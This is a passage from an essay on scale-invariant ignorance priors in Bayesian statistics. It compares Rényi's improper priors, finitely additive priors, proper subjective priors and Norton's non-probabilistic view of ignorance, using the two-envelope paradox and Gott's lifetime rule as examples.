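He recovers probabilities from these expected numbers by letting the points appear one after another in time, with the rate in each range equal to the range's weight. If the total weight is finite, there is a first point, and it falls in each range with a probability proportional to the range's weight. Under the 1/x prior, infinitely many points appear in even the shortest time, so there is no first point overall, but there is a first point between $1 and $1,000. Points appear between $10 and $100 at a rate of ln 10, and between $1 and $1,000 at a rate of ln 1,000,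 so the first point in the larger range falls in the smaller one with probability 1/3. Rényi's ratio can therefore be read as the probability that the first point to appear in a range falls in a given part of it.

Harremoës prefers this to the textbook method of cutting the prior off at some limits. You have to choose the limits before seeing the data, and some possible data, such as an amount far above your upper limit, will then give a very different posterior from the one without limits. The limits also destroy the prior's symmetry, which may have been your reason for using it.

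His interpretation has the same difficulty as McCullagh and Han's. It explains why the ratios behave like probabilities by adding points that weren't in the original problem. Rényi's theory adds nothing to the problem, but it leaves open what the conditional probabilities represent. Taraldsen and colleagues allow them to be either personal degrees of belief or physical frequencies, depending on the application.

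### What a single age tells you about a lifetime

The 1/x prior is most impressive when there is very little data. Suppose something has existed for t years, and you came across it at a random moment of its total lifetime T. For a given T, the age t has density 1/T between 0 and T. The ratio t/T has the same distribution whatever T is, so T is a scale parameter, and the prior for someone ignorant of its scale is 1/T.

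The prior times the density of the data is 1/T² for T above t, and zero for T below t, since nothing can be older than its total lifetime. The area under 1/T² from t upwards is 1/t. Dividing by it gives the posterior density

t/T² for T above t.

The probability that T is more than k times the present age is then

P(T > kt) = 1/k, for any k of at least 1.

The median lifetime is 2t, and there is a 10% chance the thing will last more than ten times its present age. The mean is infinite, because multiplying the posterior by T gives t/T, and the area under that curve is infinite. The prior had no median and assigned no probabilities to ranges, but observing the present age, t, was enough to produce a proper distribution.

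The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of prediction famous, although he reached it by another route. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) assumes that you are a random intelligent observer and derives limits on how long our species will exist. His rule gives a 95% probability that a thing's future duration is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. The posterior above gives the same probability. A future of more than t/39 means a lifetime of more than 40t/39, which has probability 39/40, and a future of more than 39t means a lifetime of more than 40t, which has probability 1/40, so the difference is 95%. In *New Scientist*, Gott takes our species to be about 200,000 years old and gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

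Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while looking at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The physicist Carlton Caves is the rule's most persistent critic. He complains in the same paper that Gott ignores the process of collecting and evaluating information about the thing in question. Caves (2008) later argued in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the two usual derivations of the rule are flawed. The Copernican principle, the idea that the moment you observe something isn't special, leads to a version of the rule, but he considers that version essentially meaningless and says it doesn't justify a prediction from a known age.

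Suppose walls of a certain kind always stand for exactly ten years. Gott's 95% range is then correct for 95% of a wall's life, and wrong only in the first and last three months. But if you know that a wall is one month old, the range is certainly wrong. The range can therefore be correct at 95% of moments without being 95% likely to be correct at the age you observe.

Gott's principle is about a random moment, but his prediction is about a particular age. The envelope argument has the same gap between step 2, which is about a random pick, and step 6, which is about a particular amount. The 1/x prior closes both gaps. For lifetimes it is the only prior that does, because no other gives P(T > kt) = 1/k at every age t. So Gott's rule is right for someone who has this prior, but a person who knows roughly how long such things last should not use it. A defender of the prior can therefore fully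 accept Caves's complaint about neglected information.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott also tests the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on May 27, 1993, and finds that the 95% range was correct for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. This is good evidence that the date fell at a random point in their time in office. It is much weaker evidence for the 1/T prior, since we would expect about 95% whatever the typical length of a leader's rule, as in the example of the ten-year walls. To test the prior, you would have to check whether the range is right equally often for leaders who had just taken office and for those who had ruled for decades.

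### No odds before the data

The main objection to Rényi's approach is that it leaves some simple questions unanswered, such as how likely X is to be below $100. Both sides of $100 have infinite weight, so there are no odds before you have data. If someone offers the ignorant Bayesian a prize for guessing correctly whether X is above or below $100, her theory gives her no basis for choosing.

Its defenders reply that the question is incomplete. "All probabilities are conditional probabilities," Taraldsen and Lindqvist write, so you have to say what you are assuming. If X is between $1 and $10,000, the probability that it is below $100 is 1/2. If X is between $1 and $1 million, the probability is 1/3. Data are often enough to make the probability well defined. For example, if something is now 20 years old, the probability that its total lifetime is below 100 years is 80%.

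This is a fair reply for a scientist who will always have data before drawing a conclusion, but it is less helpful to a person who must choose now and has no range she can assume. She can't solve the problem by widening the range until it covers every positive amount, because the answer depends on how she widens it. If the limits are $1/n and $n, the probability that X is below $100 approaches 1/2 as n grows. If they are $1/n and $n², it approaches 1/3.

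If we accept improper posteriors, the problem can persist after the data are in. Taraldsen and colleagues ask whether a quantity γ is positive, given a single measurement x whose error has an unknown typical size σ. Their prior is flat in γ and proportional to 1/σ in σ. The posterior gives infinite weight to both answers, and they admit that it isn't obvious how to decide. One method they try is to look only at γ, leave out a small interval around x, and then shrink that interval to nothing. If x is positive, the probability that γ is positive then goes to one, even when x is only 0.001 and the instrument's accuracy is unknown.

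Taking the limit another way gives a different answer. If σ is restricted to values between 1/n and n, the probability that γ is positive approaches 3/4 as n grows. This is because γ is almost certainly positive when σ is much smaller than x, the chances are about even when σ is much larger than x, and each case takes up about half of the range of ln σ. Taraldsen and colleagues leave the choice of decision rule for later work.

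Still, the theory gives no odds on X before any data because no countably additive probability distribution for X is scale-invariant. The ignorant Bayesian can have those odds and keep scale invariance only if she gives up countable additivity.

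## The view that total probability stays at one and countable additivity is given up

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti imagined a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, in which every ticket is equally likely to win. Standard probability theory rules out this lottery. If each ticket has the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of finitely many tickets can add up to more than one. If each ticket has probability zero, countable additivity makes their total probability zero, although one of them is certain to win.

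De Finetti thought a person should be allowed to find all the tickets equally likely, so he gave up countable additivity. Each ticket then has probability zero, and so does any finite set of tickets, but all the tickets together have probability one. The even numbers have probability 1/2 if the probabilities stay the same when you add one to every number, because that turns the even numbers into odd ones. The power-of-two prior for the envelopes is the same kind of lottery, except that the ticket numbers are the exponents, which can also be negative.

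*Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers 2023) reviews the arguments for giving up countable additivity. De Finetti thought it arbitrary to require additivity for countable collections but not for uncountable ones. If you pick a random point on a line one meter long, each point has probability zero, yet you are certain to pick one of them. Standard theory therefore already allows zeros to make up a total of one when there are uncountably many of them. Kolmogorov himself wrote that he had adopted the axiom of countable additivity "arbitrarily", because researchers had found it expedient.

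Another argument against countable additivity is that it forces a distribution over the whole numbers to favor small ones. For some number N, you must be 99% sure that the winning ticket is no higher than N. As Wenmackers reports, the philosopher Kevin Kelly pointed out that a scientist who checks a general law case by case must therefore expect to find a counterexample sooner rather than later if the law is false, even if she has no evidence about where it might be.

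### Where the probability goes

Suppose the ignorant Bayesian's prior for X is finitely additive and scale-invariant. For any range from a to b, with a above zero, we can choose a factor c greater than b/a. The ranges from a to b, ca to cb, c²a to c²b and so on don't overlap, and they all have the same probability because the prior is scale-invariant. If that probability were positive, enough of these ranges would have a total probability above one. So every such range has probability zero, including the range from one cent to a trillion dollars.

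The probability that X is below a must also be the same number, p, for every positive a. Then a share p of the probability lies below every positive number, and the remaining 1 − p lies above every number. X is certain to be some ordinary positive amount, yet it has probability p of being less than a cent, less than a billionth of a cent, and so on.

Scale invariance allows any p from 0 to 1, so choosing a value requires another principle. An obvious candidate is symmetry between a quantity and its reciprocal. If λ is the average rate of some event, 1/λ is the average wait, and someone who knows nothing about the scale of one knows nothing about the scale of the other. If she has the same beliefs about both, then p = 1 − p, so p is 1/2. This seems reasonable for rates and waits but less compelling for money, which has no equally natural reciprocal.

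Under Rényi's theory, the ignorant Bayesian had no basis for guessing whether X was above or below $100. Now she can assign a probability to each, and if p is 1/2, she thinks they are equally likely, whatever the threshold. She can also expect the leading digit of X to follow Benford's law, because the argument from scale invariance to that law needs only finite sums. The argument works in every number base, so she can expect the law to hold in all of them at once, which no countably additive distribution allows.

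Other questions remain open even after she has chosen p. Consider the event that X is at least 1 and has 1 digit before the decimal point, or 10 to 19 digits, or 100 to 199, and so on. These blocks and the gaps between them get longer and longer on the log scale, so scale invariance allows the event any probability from 0 to 1 − p. The blog post *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful* (2009) calls finitely additive probabilities "rather weird beasts" for a similar reason. On the whole numbers, the probabilities of individual numbers determine only the probabilities of finite sets and of sets that leave out finitely many numbers.

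### The 1/x prior and the finitely additive prior record different things

You might expect this prior to be the 1/x prior in another notation, since truncated 1/x priors approach both. But the limits differ.

Truncating the 1/x prior at 1/L and L made the probability of an amount below $100 approach 1/2 as L grew, and truncating it at 1/L and L² made that probability approach 1/3, because the amounts below $1 have weight ln L out of a total of 2 ln L in the first case and 3 ln L in the second. Every other threshold gives the same limits, so the finitely additive limits have p = 1/2 and p = 1/3. Yet each of Rényi's ratios is the same for both truncations once L is large enough, so both sequences approach the same 1/x prior.

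One can also change the ratios and keep p. If the 1/x prior is truncated at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the stretch from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ has only 1% of the probability. Replacing the 1/x density on that stretch with a flat one that has the same total changes no event's probability by more than one percentage point, but it completely changes the ratios within the stretch.

| Proper prior | Share below 1 | Probability of 10 to 100, given 1 to 1,000 |
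|---|---|---|
| 1/x from 1/L to L | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/x from 1/L to L² | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/x from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but flat in the middle | about 1/2 | 9% |

You can make the middle stretch's share of the probability shrink to zero by widening it more slowly than the outer limits. The sequence then has the same finitely additive limits as the first row, but its improper limit is the flat prior. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021), in *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*, prove the general result. Given any sequence of proper priors whose probability in every bounded region tends to zero, you can build another that has the same finitely additive limits and approaches any improper prior you choose.

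They explain that the improper limit describes the shape of the distribution inside the domain, while the finitely additive limit describes how the probability collects at the edges, which for X are zero and infinity.

One of their examples concerns an unknown proportion x between 0 and 1, with a prior from the beta distributions, a standard family with two parameters a and b. As both parameters go to zero, the improper limit is always 1/(x(1 − x)), which is equivalent to the prior 1/r for the odds r = x/(1 − x). But the share of the probability that collects near 0 depends on the ratio a/b. If the ratio approaches c, that share approaches 1/(1 + c), which is 2/3 when b is always twice a.

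The ignorant Bayesian therefore has different beliefs under the two views. With the 1/x prior, she thinks that the ranges from $10 to $100 and from $100 to $1,000 are equally likely, and has no opinion about p. With the finitely additive prior, she has an opinion about p, but both ranges have probability zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is undefined. She can add the missing ratios as separate judgments, but her unconditional probabilities don't determine them. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, developed a theory of conditional probabilities that covers events of probability zero.

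Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié add that statisticians never use such priors in practice. Nobody can write one down explicitly, and information about the edges alone is hard to interpret.

### Even odds at every amount

The strongest technical result in favor of finite additivity concerns a betting game. In *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, Heath and Sudderth (1976) describe a master of ceremonies who picks a value for an unknown quantity and then draws data from the corresponding distribution. After everyone sees the data, a bookie posts odds on the unknown quantity and a gambler places a finite number of bets. The bookie's odds are *coherent* if no strategy gives the gambler an expected profit above some fixed positive amount for every value of the unknown quantity. Heath and Sudderth prove that posterior probabilities are coherent exactly when they come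 from some finitely additive prior.

In the envelope game, the unknown quantity is X and the data are the amount A in your envelope. Their theorem for problems with this kind of symmetry shows that a scale-invariant prior has a posterior under which X is equally likely to be A or A/2. Even odds at every amount are therefore coherent. Any invariant prior gives this posterior, so people who disagree about p will agree on these odds once they open the envelope.

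Steps 2 and 6 of the switching argument are now both true, which neither a proper prior nor Rényi's theory allows. The impossibility proof by Samet and colleagues doesn't apply here because its last step requires countable additivity.

The player in Thomas Cover's guessing game picks a random threshold and beats even odds for every pair of amounts. Her advantage depends on the chance that the threshold falls between the two amounts. The ranges from $1 to $2, $2 to $4, $4 to $8 and so on share a total probability of at most one, so for some amounts her advantage is as close to zero as you like. Her expected profit is positive for every X, but it has no positive lower bound. Heath and Sudderth's definition doesn't count such profits. They acknowledge that one could adopt a stricter definition, and the ignorant Bayesian's odds would then fail.

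### Two bets that lose together

A *partition* divides the possibilities into cells, such as one for each value that an observation could have. A probability is *conglomerable* over a partition if the probability of every event lies within the range of its conditional probabilities given the cells. If you know that you will be at least 90% sure of something whatever you observe, you should be at least 90% sure of it now. Countable additivity guarantees conglomerability over any partition with countably many cells, while finite additivity alone guarantees it only when there are finitely many.

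Suppose the ignorant Bayesian has the same scale-invariant beliefs about two unrelated amounts, x and y. First let p = 0, so she is certain that each amount exceeds any number she can name. Nothing distinguishes x from y, so she thinks x is larger with probability 1/2. A bookie offers her a bet that pays $20 if x exceeds y and costs her $10 if it doesn't, and she accepts.

The bookie then shows her x. Whatever its value, x is a definite number, so she is certain that y exceeds it and accepts a second bet, which pays $1 if y exceeds x and costs her $100 if it doesn't. She now loses money in every case. If x is larger, she wins $20 on the first bet and loses $100 on the second. If y is larger, she loses $10 on the first and wins $1 on the second. If they are equal, she loses both bets.

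With p = 1/2 these bets don't work. After seeing x, she still thinks y is equally likely to be above or below it, so she refuses the second bet. For any other p, seeing x changes her probability that y is larger from 1/2 to 1 − p, and the bookie can choose stakes that exploit the change.

Symmetry between X and 1/X does not protect her, because the bookie can offer bets on which amount is further from $1 as a ratio, so that $1,000 and a tenth of a cent are equally far away. Before seeing either amount, she again thinks each is equally likely to be the further one. If x turns out to be $1,000, then y is nearer to $1 only if it lies between a tenth of a cent and $1,000, which has probability zero. She is then certain that y is further away, and the same is true for any other x and for every p.

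*The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) presents a similar example by Paul Lévy, with pairs of positive whole numbers (i, j). If you learn i, you are certain that j is larger, and if you learn j, you are certain that i is larger. Whatever probability you first gave to j being larger, it conflicts with at least one of these certainties.

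They also show how large the conflict can get. Any finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive part and a part that contains nothing countably additive. An event's probability can differ from all its conditional probabilities by almost the weight of the second part, but never by more. For someone who gives 90% weight to a proper prior and 10% to a scale-invariant one, the difference is therefore at most 10 percentage points. The ignorant Bayesian's prior has no countably additive part, so she is 99% sure of some events even though she knows that an observation will leave her less than 1% sure of them, whatever the result.

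Jaynes thought that such paradoxes come from careless use of limits. Suppose you draw i and j independently from the numbers 1 to N. Once you know i, the probability that j is larger is (N − i)/N. Averaged over all i, that is just under 1/2, so there is no paradox. If you hold i fixed and let N grow, the probability approaches 1, but no N makes it close to 1 for every i at once. The conflict appears only if you take the limit separately for each i and then combine the results. Wenmackers quotes Jaynes as calling finite additivity a euphemism for "reversing the proper order of approaching limits".

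### What the defenders reply

De Finetti required only that a finite number of bets never produce a certain loss. The player in the infinite lottery meets this requirement. She thinks each ticket is worthless, so she would give you any of them for nothing, but she is sure to lose the prize only if she gives you infinitely many. The two-bet argument also involves infinitely many bets, because the bookie has to plan a separate second bet for every possible x. But the ignorant Bayesian will face only two bets and will lose money on them, so the infinite plan doesn't help her much.

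Another defense is that x is real evidence. If p is 0, then for any number she could name, such as a trillion, she was certain that x would exceed it. Any x is therefore astonishingly small, and it is reasonable to expect y to be larger. The difficulty with this defense is that she knew before seeing x that it would astonish her.

A better reply is that, under de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, countably additive probabilities also fail to be conglomerable over some uncountable partitions. Demanding conglomerability only for countable partitions therefore means choosing a stopping point, as de Finetti said of demanding countable additivity. Still, the standard theory has fewer failures, and the two bets don't depend on them.

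In *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, Bartha (2004) argues that a slightly more general version of the usual betting argument allows us to give up countable additivity for the infinite lottery. But he thinks that such exceptions "can be identified and quarantined" and don't justify wider doubts about the axiom. Ignorance of scale would be a natural candidate for such an exception, since the power-of-two prior is itself an infinite lottery.

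The importance of losing conglomerability also depends on the partition. *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors*, a set of course slides, gives a case in which the loss spoils an ordinary inference. Two independent counts have averages θ and λθ. You have a proper prior for θ and a flat improper prior for the factor λ. Since you know nothing about λ, you should learn nothing about θ from the second count. But Bayes' rule changes your beliefs about θ in the same way whatever the second count is. With the slides' prior for θ, the probability that the first count is 2 falls from 3/16 to 1/8, and you know before you see the second count that it will fall.

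The prior 1/λ avoids this problem. If the second count is at least one, the integral over λ doesn't depend on θ, so your beliefs about θ stay the same. If the count is zero, the integral is infinite. This result counts in favor of the 1/x prior, because λ is the kind of scale factor for which Jeffreys and Jaynes recommended it.

In the envelope game too, conglomerability holds for bounded payoffs over the partition that matters most, the possible amounts in your envelope. This follows from Heath and Sudderth's definition of a posterior, which requires that averaging over the data give the same answer as averaging over the unknown quantity. But the gain from swapping is unbounded, so the ignorant Bayesian can accept that swapping has a positive average gain at every amount and still deny that it has one before she opens the envelope.

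Giving up countable additivity can also weaken the guarantee that people learn from experience. Bayesians often appeal to theorems showing that, as data accumulate, the posterior probability of a hypothesis almost certainly approaches one if it is true and zero if it is false. The usual proofs assume countable additivity. *Beyond Finite Additivity* reports that de Finetti considered the finitely additive versions of these theorems strong enough.

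Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, construct a finitely additive probability for which a weaker form of the guarantee holds and a stronger form fails. The posteriors approach the truth with probability one, and for any margin of error, they all come within that margin by some common time, except on an unlikely set of data sequences. The stronger form requires a single unlikely set that works for every margin. A small change to the construction restores the stronger form but not countable additivity, so a person who accepts only finite additivity may or may not have the stronger guarantee.

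### Infinitesimal probabilities

We can also give each ticket in the infinite lottery a positive but infinitely small probability. Such a number, called an *infinitesimal*, is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The real numbers don't include any, but some larger number systems do. In a theory that Wenmackers developed with Vieri Benci and Leon Horsten, the lottery has an infinite number α of tickets, each with probability 1/α. With a suitable definition of an infinite sum, these probabilities add up to exactly one.

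Rounding off the infinitesimals gives a finitely additive probability but loses the ratios between them. If every power of two has the same infinitesimal probability and you then learn that X is 1, 2 or 4, those ratios give each value a probability of 1/3. The unrounded prior can therefore represent both the relative probabilities of ordinary values and the shares of probability near zero and infinity.

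But it can't be scale-invariant. The theory requires every possible event to have a positive probability, including the event that X is above 1 but no higher than 2, so X is less likely to be above 2 than above 1. Scale invariance requires these two probabilities to be equal, because doubling X turns "above 1" into "above 2". Wenmackers mentions conflicts with invariance among the objections that philosophers still debate. In the power-of-two case, the difference between the two probabilities is only 1/α. Rounding removes it but also brings back the zero probabilities that the infinitesimals replaced.

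## The view that every real state of belief is a proper prior

Most people would be surprised to find a million dollars in an envelope, and anyone would be astonished to find a googol (10¹⁰⁰), which is far more money than exists. The 1/x prior doesn't reflect this, because it gives the range from 10⁹⁹ to 10¹⁰⁰ dollars the same weight as the range from $10 to $100. So perhaps no Bayesian is ever completely ignorant about scale. Everyone's real beliefs about an amount would then form a proper prior, and 1/x would be a wrong but sometimes convenient description of them.

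This view is a form of subjective Bayesianism, the school of de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage. For a subjectivist, a prior records what a particular person believes. Kass and Wasserman (1996) remark in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that a subjectivist therefore has no pressing need for a way to express ignorance. De Finetti would have allowed a prior that is not countably additive, but this view requires countable additivity.

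The philosopher David Chalmers regards the limit on the world's money as a distraction, so in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers, 1994) he stipulates that the amounts can be any positive real number. But making every amount possible doesn't make every scale equally credible. A proper prior can allow for any amount, as long as there are some limits between which you are 99% sure the amount lies. Chalmers himself then says that the amounts must come from some probability distribution.

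### The envelopes with a real prior

Neath and Farrar (2019), in *Paradox Problems as a Tool for Understanding Statistical Reasoning*, credit this treatment of the envelopes to Christensen and Utts, who published it in 1992. If π is your prior for the smaller amount X and you find a dollars, the probability that yours is the smaller amount is

π(a) / (π(a) + π(a/2)).

This is correct for a list of separate amounts, but for a density, π(a/2) must be halved, because doubling X spreads the same weight over twice the range. Neath and Farrar leave out the halving and conclude that even odds at every amount require a flat prior on X. Gill noticed the same mistake in many well-known authors.

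Suppose your beliefs about ln X follow a bell curve centered on ln 100 with a standard deviation of 1, so you are about two-thirds sure that X is between $37 and $272. If you find $50, the probability that yours is the smaller amount is 67%, and the other envelope holds $75 on average. If you find $1,000, the probability is 20%, and the other envelope holds $807 on average. Swapping gains money on average if you find less than about $384 and loses money on average if you find more.

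Neath and Farrar think the original argument confuses evidence with belief. Finding $50 has probability 1/2 whether X is $50 or $25, so the evidence favors neither value. In step 6, you conclude from this that the two values are equally probable, which follows only if your prior also gave them equal probability.

Gill calls it "a cheap way out" to dismiss steps 6 and 7 because no proper prior makes them exactly true, since a very wide proper prior makes them nearly true. If the bell curve above had a standard deviation of 3, for example, you should swap if you find any amount up to about $1.1 million.

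Some proper priors still favour swapping whatever amount you find, and Broome (1995) describes examples in *The two-envelope paradox*. If X is 2ⁿ dollars with probability (1/4)(3/4)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the other envelope is worth on average 8/7 of any amount you find from $2 up, and twice as much if you find $1. Insisting on a proper prior therefore refutes step 6 as written, but not every argument for perpetual swapping.

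### Surprise and scores

A more general argument for proper priors is that a good prior gives a high probability to the truth. With a proper prior, making some amounts more probable makes others less so, and the truth may be among those made more probable. Someone who spreads belief evenly over infinitely many factors of ten gives each an infinitely small share, and will be infinitely surprised by whichever is correct. Some proper prior will therefore do better.

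One reply is that the 1/x prior doesn't assign a probability to any range of amounts before there are data, so it can't make any amount surprising. The same reply applies to the two bets that lose together, since they rely on the probabilities of a finitely additive prior. But the argument works against truncated priors whose limits keep widening. If you widen the limits from 8 factors of ten to 80, the probability of the range from $10 to $100 falls from 1/8 to 1/80, and it keeps falling as you widen them further. Anyone who has to give odds before seeing data should stop widening the limits at some point.

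After the data are in, the comparison can favor 1/x. Suppose a computer draws n random numbers evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum B. Several people start with priors proportional to different powers of B, and after the draws each one's score is the logarithm of the posterior density at the true value. For the prior Bᵃ, the average score is

ln k − k/n − ln B, where k = n − a − 1.

This is highest when k = n, that is, when a = −1. The 1/B prior therefore beats every other power on average, whatever B is and however many numbers the computer draws. With two draws, it beats the flat prior by 0.19, so the density it gives the true value is typically 21% higher.

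An opponent of improper priors might find it suspicious that 1/B beats the flat prior for every B. If two people bet on the land area of Asia, who wins should depend on the area. That is a good reason to reject the flat prior, but not 1/B, which doesn't beat every proper prior in this way. Someone who was confident that B was near 100 will score better than 1/B if it is, and worse if it is far from 100. A subjectivist can accept all this and add that people usually know something about B and should use it.

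Some seemingly modest judgments require an improper prior. Suppose you measure something three times with an instrument of unknown accuracy, and you think the third reading has a 1/3 chance of falling between the first two, whatever they are. This seems reasonable because each reading is equally likely to be the middle one. If the errors follow a bell curve, a prior that is flat in the quantity being measured and proportional to 1/σ in the typical error σ gives exactly this probability.

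Under any proper prior, the gap between the first two readings is evidence about whether the third will fall between them. As in Gill's Theorem 1, this is because the first two readings are further apart on average when they are the two extremes. A subjectivist would say that people actually think this way. If two readings on a bathroom scale were a ton apart, you would expect the third to fall between them.

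### When the data make the prior unimportant

If nobody believes the 1/x prior, its usefulness needs another explanation. The usual one is that it gives nearly the same posterior as the prior you really hold. Let g be your real prior, written as a density for ln x, and let the likelihood be the probability of the data given each value of x. g doesn't have to be flat over all values of ln x. The two posteriors nearly agree if g is almost constant where the likelihood is large and not so much higher elsewhere that it makes up for the small likelihood there.

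To check this with numbers, let λ be the average number of events per day, and compare 1/λ with the proper prior whose density is proportional to

λ^(c−1) e^(−cλ), with c = 0.01.

Suppose you see 20 events in 10 days. The 1/λ prior gives a posterior mean of 2 events per day and a 95% range from 1.22 to 2.97. The proper prior gives a mean of 1.999 and the same range to two decimals. Its density for ln λ varies by less than 1% over that range.

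Now suppose you watch for one day and see nothing, which leaves the posterior from 1/λ improper. The proper prior gives a proper posterior, but you wouldn't want to rely on it:

| c | Posterior median of λ, in events per day |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |

All three priors look vague, but here the answer comes almost entirely from c.

Kass and Wasserman draw the same lesson from statistical practice. Suppose the true averages of several schools vary around a common value by a typical amount τ, and you have a small sample from each school. The data can't rule out that τ is zero, so the prior 1/τ gives an improper posterior. Using a very wide bell curve for ln τ instead makes the posterior proper, but its 95% range for τ depends heavily on the width you chose. If large samples clearly show that τ is positive, you can cut off the values near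 zero at almost any sensible point and get the same range. Kass and Wasserman say that in this case even an improper posterior is "a mere technicality".

Their other example involves many unknowns. Suppose you measure 100 quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and want the sum of their squares. If all the true values are zero, the squares of the measurements add up to about 100 because of the errors. The flat prior adds another 100, so the estimate is about 200, although the true sum is 0. Replacing the flat prior with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 1,000 makes almost no difference.

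Kass and Wasserman conclude that impropriety itself isn't the main practical problem. When an improper prior behaves badly, this is a warning that the data contain little information about something you want to know, and a vague proper prior will probably behave badly too. A subjectivist therefore probably can't avoid the trouble by choosing wide limits, but this doesn't count against one whose prior contains real information. Kass and Wasserman recommend standard priors mainly for large samples.

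How much data you need to get a posterior with a finite total also depends on which improper prior you use. The blog post *Improper Priors* (2016) starts with a flat prior for the standard deviation σ of a bell curve centered on zero. After one observation, 6, the posterior's total is still infinite, but after a second, 42, it is finite. With a prior of 1/σ, one observation would have been enough.

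### Proper priors that approach 1/x

Jaynes opened his draft chapter *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994) by quoting Gauss's protest that infinity is "merely a figure of speech, the true meaning being a limit". On this view, 1/x is shorthand for a sequence of proper priors. But as the range of a truncated 1/x prior widens, its density shrinks towards zero at every point, so the sequence doesn't converge to any prior in the ordinary sense.

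Bioche and Druilhet (2016), in *Approximation of improper priors*, solve this by giving each prior in the sequence its own multiplier. A sequence of priors converges *q-vaguely* to a prior Π if there are positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … such that aₙ times the nth prior approaches Π on every bounded region. Formally, the integral of every continuous function that is zero outside such a region must converge. For a positive quantity, the region must also stay away from zero. The 1/x prior truncated at 1/n and n has density 1/(2x ln n) between those limits. Multiplying by 2 ln n gives exactly 1/x there, so the sequence converges q-vaguely to the 1/x prior.

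The limit is unique up to a constant factor. The multipliers cancel in the ratio of two regions' weights, so the limit of each ratio depends only on the sequence, and any two limits of the same sequence must agree on every ratio.

The multipliers aₙ must grow without bound, because each proper prior has total weight one and the limit has infinite weight. For a fixed region, aₙ times the region's probability approaches a finite number, so the probability must approach zero. If the prior is cut off at 1/n and n dollars, the range from $10 to $100 has probability 1/12 when n is a million and 1/200 when n is a googol.

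Bioche and Druilhet show that the variance of the priors in such a sequence (their spread around the mean) must keep growing if the quantity can lie anywhere on the real line, the mean stays fixed, and every region of the line has positive weight in the limit. They also show that it need not grow in general. For example, if you truncate 1/x at e^(−M³) and M, the priors approach 1/x as M grows, while their variance shrinks to zero. Nearly all the probability moves towards zero, where differences in dollars are tiny even if the ratios are huge.

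Bioche and Druilhet also prove that every improper prior is a limit of proper ones, and they take this as a reason to include improper priors in the theory. The audiences who objected to Taraldsen and Lindqvist drew the opposite conclusion. The theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because every proper prior is also a limit of improper ones. You can construct these by adding to the proper prior an improper one multiplied by smaller and smaller positive numbers.

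The vanishing probabilities matter more for the subjectivist. If you are nearly certain that an envelope holds between a cent and a million dollars, your prior isn't far along any such sequence. It may resemble 1/x between those limits, but then using 1/x is justified because the data fall there, not because your prior is part of a sequence. Convergence of the priors also doesn't ensure that the posteriors are close for most data, so some statisticians require a stricter kind of convergence.

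### Who chooses the limits?

Jeffreys came to think that scientists could choose priors by agreement, a change Kass and Wasserman trace through his books. In 1931, he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns another is "simply wrong". The 1957 edition of the book omits that passage. By 1955, he was suggesting that if several methods of choosing priors proved equally good, an international agreement could settle the matter, as it had for units of measurement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

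He still believed that people could be ignorant, but he no longer needed a single correct prior to represent their ignorance. Kass and Wasserman compare a prior chosen by convention to a default option in a computer package, and report that most of their colleagues had come to accept this interpretation. A default is useful to scientists who want comparable results, but it doesn't settle what the envelope player should believe.

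A proper default also needs limits, and the amounts they represent depend on the unit. Suppose the convention is to truncate 1/x at 0.001 and 1,000, and you find $15. If you work in dollars, the amount is well inside the limits, so the odds are even and the other envelope is worth $18.75 on average. If you work in cents, you have found 1,500, which is above the upper limit for X, so yours must be the larger amount and the other envelope holds $7.50. Under this convention, you would swap if you worked in dollars but keep your envelope if you worked in cents.

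Avoiding sharp limits doesn't help. Kass and Wasserman describe a proper prior for the positive whole numbers that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen derived from the problem of assigning them short binary codes. It is close to 1/n, but falls just fast enough to have a finite total without a cutoff. It gives the number 1 a probability of about 35%, and the numbers 1 to 3 a total of about 60%. If you apply it to an amount of money, you are therefore about 60% sure that the amount is at most $3 when you count in whole dollars, but at most three cents when you count in whole cents.

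A subjectivist would answer that the limits should come from what you know about money, not from a rule about numbers. If you think nobody would put more than $10,000 in an envelope, you also think nobody would put in more than a million cents, so the unit makes no difference. This is a good answer for real envelopes, but it is harder to apply if someone tells you only that a quantity is positive, without saying what it measures or in what unit. You could still make up a proper prior, but you would have no belief to base its limits on.

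## The view that ignorance is not a probability distribution

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a prior when you know only that a quantity is positive. He argues that two simple principles determine exactly what complete ignorance is, and that the result doesn't obey the rules of probability.

### Norton's argument

Both principles rest on the idea that a difference in belief needs a reason. The *principle of indifference* is that you should believe two outcomes equally if you have no grounds for preferring one to the other. The *principle of the invariance of ignorance* applies to descriptions of a whole problem. If two descriptions cover the same possibilities and differ only in their labels, your ignorance should look the same under both. Norton requires the symmetry to be perfect, meaning that the same relabeling that takes you from one description to the other must also take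 you back.

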